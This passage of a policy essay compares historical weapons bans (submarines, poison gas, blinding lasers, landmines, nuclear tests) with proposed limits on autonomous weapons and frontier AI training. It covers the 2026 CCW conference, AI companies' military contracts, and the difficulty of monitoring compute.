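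Submarines are a useful comparison because governments renewed a rule that had already failed, and it failed again. Agreements in 1930 and 1936 repeated the requirement that a submarine warn a merchant ship before attacking and protect the ship's crew. A submarine had to surface to do this, and an armed merchant ship could then ram or shell it. On 3 September 1939, Germany ordered its submarines to obey the rule, but it began making exceptions within weeks. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

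The gas rules worked better after governments changed them. The 1925 protocol banned the use of poison gas however an army delivered it, which closed the canister loophole. Landmine campaigners likewise asked for a complete ban after they saw that rules about where to put mines had failed. In both cases, the earlier rule was useful mainly because negotiators could see what to change. This benefit was smaller than defenders of early bans usually claim, and it came only after many people had died.

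## What the cases imply for limits on advanced AI

People who want limits on artificial intelligence hope to agree on them before the technology has killed many people. Some proposed limits would cover particular military uses, above all autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Others would cover the development of the most capable general-purpose models, whoever builds them and for whatever purpose.

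Like the ban on blinding lasers, a ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit one use of a technology and leave the rest alone. A limit on AI models themselves has no close precedent among the ten cases. Governments restricted military uses of lasers, rockets and microbes, but never tried to stop progress in the underlying science and technology.

### The dispute over the laser precedent

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch sent CCW delegates a memo recommending the ban on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The memo found that the two weapons raised many of the same concerns. Both seemed to violate the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. Both were likely to reach criminals and repressive governments, and the ICRC had expected a blinding laser to cost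 no more than a rifle. Governments also feared that banning either weapon would hold back useful technology. That fear proved wrong for lasers, which armies still use to guide weapons and surgeons use to correct eyesight.

Human Rights Watch conceded in the memo that blinding lasers are one type of weapon and would not have changed warfare much, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might revolutionize it. It thought this difference made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

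Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, on the Lawfare website, that the same differences make a ban on autonomous weapons much less likely. Crootof merged the two 2015 reviews of weapons bans into a list of twelve favourable conditions and found that autonomous weapons clearly met only one, an active public campaign. The weapons are useful where a person could not survive or react fast enough. They mostly deliver ordinary munitions, so they need not cause unusual wounds. Some were already in service, and nobody had agreed how to distinguish them from those campaigners wanted to ban. Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation, partly because they can't see how autonomous a weapon is.

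Human Rights Watch mainly explained why a ban would be desirable, and Crootof why it would be hard to achieve. Both can be right, but only Crootof's argument bears on whether campaigners can repeat the success of 1995.

The war in Ukraine has since strengthened Crootof's case. An army without blinding lasers could use dazzlers or rifles. But when jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, a drone that can find its own target may still hit it. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, but the cable limits their range and each drone still needs an operator.

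Some supporters of a treaty now propose a narrower one. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn suggests banning only systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulating the rest. Nunn warns against defining a weapon by its main purpose. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and governments have long argued about whether that includes munitions that burn people but may have been designed for something else. Nunn would instead regulate what a system is permitted to do. Even without a ban, governments could require armies to record a system's actions and settings so that investigators could reconstruct an attack.

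These are sensible ways to draft a rule, but Nunn gives timing too much credit for the laser ban. Governments limited lasers earlier than landmines, but armies also valued landmines more. The rules on aerial bombing came early too, and they failed once aircraft became useful.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Ten years later they asked a group of government experts to work out "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 128 parties began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November, the same kind of meeting that had adopted the laser protocol.

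Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). A campaign group's count of 98 also included states that were only open to negotiating such rules, according to JURIST. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, 2026).

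Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so much of the bargaining took place in informal meetings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker overnight. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the successive drafts support this account. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) is the source for some of the earlier proposals, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) is the source for the American one.

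| Text | What states would do | Form of the result | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate for 25 days | Draft protocol | 2027 |
| Committee chair, 23 October | Negotiate for 30 days over two years | Draft protocol | 2028 |
| United States, first day | Discuss guidelines | Non-binding | Five years |
| Draft at about 2:00 on 21 November | "Negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" | Left open | 2028 |
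| Final text, about two hours later | "Elaborate" an instrument | Left open | 2028 |

The experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But any party can still block a binding protocol.

In January 1995 only 25 states supported a laser protocol, a quarter of the number that wanted binding rules in 2026. The main difference was that in 1995 a single government opposed having any protocol, and its senior defence officials found they had no real need for the weapon, while the objectors in 2026 included several major military powers that were investing in autonomy. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only a month before the conference. This fits the structural view much better than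 it fits a prediction based on the number of supporters.

The supporters have other options. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition, pointed out in August that a majority of the parties, 65 or more, could have the UN Secretary-General call a negotiating conference open to all states. The supporters could also leave the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did. Either way, a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Such a treaty might still do some good, since the landmine ban influenced the United States for about two decades without its joining. But American commanders had less use for mines than they expect to have for autonomous drones.

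Governments agree more readily to narrower promises. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so both gave up little by agreeing. Neither has a reliable way to check that the other is keeping the promise.

### Whether AI companies can restrain armed forces

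Private companies build the most capable American models, and armed forces are their customers. In principle, a company can refuse to sell its models for a particular military use, an option no supplier of germ weapons at Fort Detrick had. Disputes in 2025 and 2026 show how much power companies have to refuse.

Company policies have not been a stable limit. After employee protests in 2018, Google did not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses a year earlier. By the summer of 2025, the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

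In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft enforced its terms against a national army, but the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to another American cloud company.

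The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was more serious. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, though he did not reject the weapons in principle. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not limit lawful military operations.

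On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, but it also accepted that the Pentagon could use them for all lawful purposes.

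Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation that rested on a different law. The lawsuits concerned whether the government could punish Anthropic for its position, so even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to buy AI on Anthropic's terms.

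Anthropic had some bargaining power because its model was already running on classified networks, where the Pentagon could not replace it quickly. But several companies sell models of similar quality, so a single refusal mostly changes who gets the contract. Company limits would restrain an army more if all the leading suppliers adopted them, or if a law required them. Voluntary limits might not last, since each company would gain business by dropping them, and a law would be an ordinary political decision about military use.

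The government depends on civilian suppliers for AI, though it can choose among them. This is the reverse of the internet case, where the armed forces let civilians take over a network because the military could build another for itself.

### The structural tests applied to the most capable models

Limiting the models themselves looks even harder if the tests from the earlier cases are a guide. Governments value the technology highly, and nothing else does the same range of jobs. The same model can write software, plan supplies for an army and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers, so outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian development. AI is also spreading through whole economies, so inspectors would see much that has nothing to do with weapons. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall into their "dead zone".

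That conclusion fits most military uses of AI better than it fits the training of new models. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, usually run on thousands of specialized chips in one or a few places. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that such a cluster is a physical industrial installation. It draws a lot of power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain. An outsider can see much of this without entering the building.

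A limit on all large training runs would also avoid having to sort them into military and civilian runs, because inspectors would only need to know each run's size. The Antarctic Treaty similarly banned all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. But peaceful explosions in Antarctica were a distant possibility that nobody depended on. A broad limit on AI training would have a much higher economic cost because it would restrict a large and growing civilian industry.

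### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, tested the idea of monitoring on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and undeclared ones would be illegal. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was building, without capping anything.

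To make this work, AI laboratories and data-centre operators would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would receive reports on how they used their chips, compare these with chip inventories, and ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. They would also need to catch violations during training, because a monitor that finds out after a developer has trained and copied the model can't give much warning.

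The first difficulty is the trade-off at the centre of Vaynman and Volpe's theory, that information used to check compliance can also reveal secrets. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the answers, the monitor could also learn how quickly a country could expand its computing in a crisis, which sites do secret work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its research.

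Daley adds that improvements in monitoring both ease this problem and worsen it. An analyst with good AI tools could combine a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, hiring records and electricity use to work out when a rival's next model would be ready. The inspected country also has to worry about what someone might learn from the stored data with the tools available in ten years. More powerful monitoring can therefore make that country less willing to accept it.

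In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would have to be inspected on site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, not seismologists' calculations. The inspections also offered opportunities to spy. The two sides disagreed about procedures as well, and they left underground tests out of the treaty they signed that year.

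Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. An AI agreement would invite similar arguments. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret training run the monitoring system must be able to detect, how quickly it must do so, and how to count a run that a developer had split among several sites.

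According to Daley, these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

Some chips might help by producing cryptographic proof of how they were used without revealing what they computed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tests, but nobody has shown that the method would withstand a hostile state. Daley also recommends that both countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, but their work took two decades, which Daley thinks is too slow for AI.

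The loop is a plausible risk but not inevitable. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted detailed inspections of their nuclear missiles, despite decades of mutual suspicion, because both had come to want the agreement. An AI agreement could also follow the partial test ban and cover only the largest and most visible training runs. But the superpowers kept developing nuclear weapons through underground tests for nearly three more decades, and AI developers might do the same with whatever an agreement left out.

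### Computing limits and more efficient training

Efficient training is the main thing an agreement might leave out. A limit on computing works only if more capable models need more computing. Daley points out that better algorithms change this relationship, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a model it was meant to prevent.

Governments have already set fixed thresholds for AI training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same figure. As training becomes more efficient, developers can use runs below such a threshold to train models that once needed runs above it.

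More efficient algorithms also make training easier to hide. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, running at 40 per cent of their top speed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result a year later with about 5,000 chips, and a year after that with about 800, which would be hard to spot from space.

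If governments lowered the threshold every year to keep up, it would cover more companies and universities, and inspectors would have to visit more of them. This would move the agreement away from a few recognizable sites and towards the dead zone. Daley identifies another gap, which is that developers can make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question.

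Computing still matters, because developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A limit on a country's total stock of advanced chips might therefore slow progress more than a limit on any single training run, but it would be harder to accept because the same chips serve paying customers. Governments could instead limit what models can do and test for those capabilities. That would address the real concern more directly, but testers would need access to the model itself, which is probably a laboratory's most valuable secret.

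Monitoring computing may still be worthwhile as a temporary measure. The missile agreements of the 1970s also relied on what satellites could detect at the time. Governments would need to revise an AI agreement much more often.

### Who might campaign for limits

On the contingent view, a limit depends on who pushes for it. Most of the roles that led to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers have been filled for autonomous weapons. The Red Cross again provides legal arguments and publicity, this time alongside the UN Secretary-General and the pope. Brazil, Austria and five other states now keep the subject on the agenda, as Sweden did then. No one has yet done what William Perry did as US defence secretary, when he reversed American policy in a single summer.

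Campaigners against autonomous weapons also have weaker images to use. In 1994 the Red Cross could print a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas, but an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as any other drone. The campaigners object to how the decision to kill is made. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies is "a moral red line" and that better technology can't fix the problem. People may well share that view, but it is more abstract than a photograph of a blinded soldier.

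The ban on anti-personnel mines may be the best existing prohibition for the campaign against autonomous weapons to build on, since a mine also harms whoever sets it off without anyone choosing the victim. But five countries left that ban in 2025 and 2026, which is a setback for the campaign.

For the most capable models, the closest equivalent to Matthew Meselson would be a respected scientist with access to a head of government and no stake in the programme. Many of the best-informed AI researchers work for the companies that build the models. When they warn that their own products are dangerous, they are more believable because the warning goes against their financial interest, though it also advertises how powerful the products are. Independent scientists campaign too. An institute founded by Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who criticized the Geneva outcome,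 published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but none of the leading companies paused.

Nixon could also end the offensive biological weapons programme by announcement, because the government owned it. A president who wanted to stop private companies from training larger models would probably need Congress to pass a law, and would face an industry with far more money and voters than Fort Detrick had.

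Meselson's main argument, that a rich country should want weapons of mass destruction to stay expensive, does apply to one part of the problem of limiting AI. If AI models make it cheap to design a dangerous germ, the United States and China both have reason to prevent that, whatever they think about competing in other ways. Campaigners could try to add a limit on this capability to the existing ban on biological weapons. This seems more achievable than a general cap because it would restrict only a small part of what the models can do.

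### Whether it is still early

Renic thought the best time to set a rule is when a usable weapon seems imminent. For autonomous weapons, that time is passing or has passed, depending on how one defines them. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In 2026 the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* called them "already a reality". Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said armed forces had used drones that strike independently, but so far only in a few places.

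The timetable from Geneva is slow by comparison. Even if governments agree on a binding protocol as soon as the experts report in 2028, it would not enter into force until about 2031 if it took as long as the laser protocol, which needed almost three years. By then many armies may depend on autonomous weapons, as they depended on landmines in 1995. Nunn adds in an article for the Lieber Institute that the spread of targeting software through armies and suppliers is much harder to undo than a minefield, which deminers can map and clear.

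A limit on the most capable models could still count as early in one sense, because the systems it would prevent do not exist yet. Dulles made a similar case for the Antarctic Treaty in 1958, arguing that governments should act before a place became useful. But nobody was making money from Antarctic bases then, whereas AI companies and their investors have already spent heavily in the expectation of better models. As a result, much of the opposition that normally grows after deployment already exists.

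### If a lead in AI is decisive

A stronger objection to all of these comparisons is that governments in the earlier cases gave up weapons they could do without, and a rival who cheated would have gained little. If a country believes that the first to build much more capable AI would gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, it could consider cheating worth almost any risk. It could also fear that a single violation by a rival would leave it permanently behind, even if the treaty had held for years.

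Daley accepts much of this. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity, because each side could destroy the other whatever it did. A country that expects to win the AI race and keep its lead has little reason even to warn its rival. A country that expects to lose would welcome an agreement but can't sign one alone. Daley therefore says the nuclear comparison can show how to monitor AI, but not that the leading country would want an agreement.

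The historical record does little to answer this objection. No government in the ten cases kept to a limit on something it believed would decide its future. The closest attempt was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed while the United States alone had the bomb.

Later events weaken one part of the objection, however. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and did not give the United States lasting control over its rivals. Officials had disagreed widely about how long it would last, and many overestimated. Governments could make the same mistake about a lead in AI. Algorithms are easier to copy than bomb factories, and a leader that doubts it can stay ahead has some reason to want limits while it can still shape them. Daley likewise thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

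A government might also come to fear its own models. The Starfish Prime nuclear test damaged satellites belonging to the United States, which had conducted it, and one argument against germ weapons was that nobody could be sure of controlling them. If officials concluded that they could not reliably control the next generation of AI, they would see less advantage in being first and might accept a limit even without much trust in their rival. The structural view allows for this because it depends on how useful planners think a technology is when they decide. But officials in Washington and Beijing would both have to reach that conclusion at about the same time.
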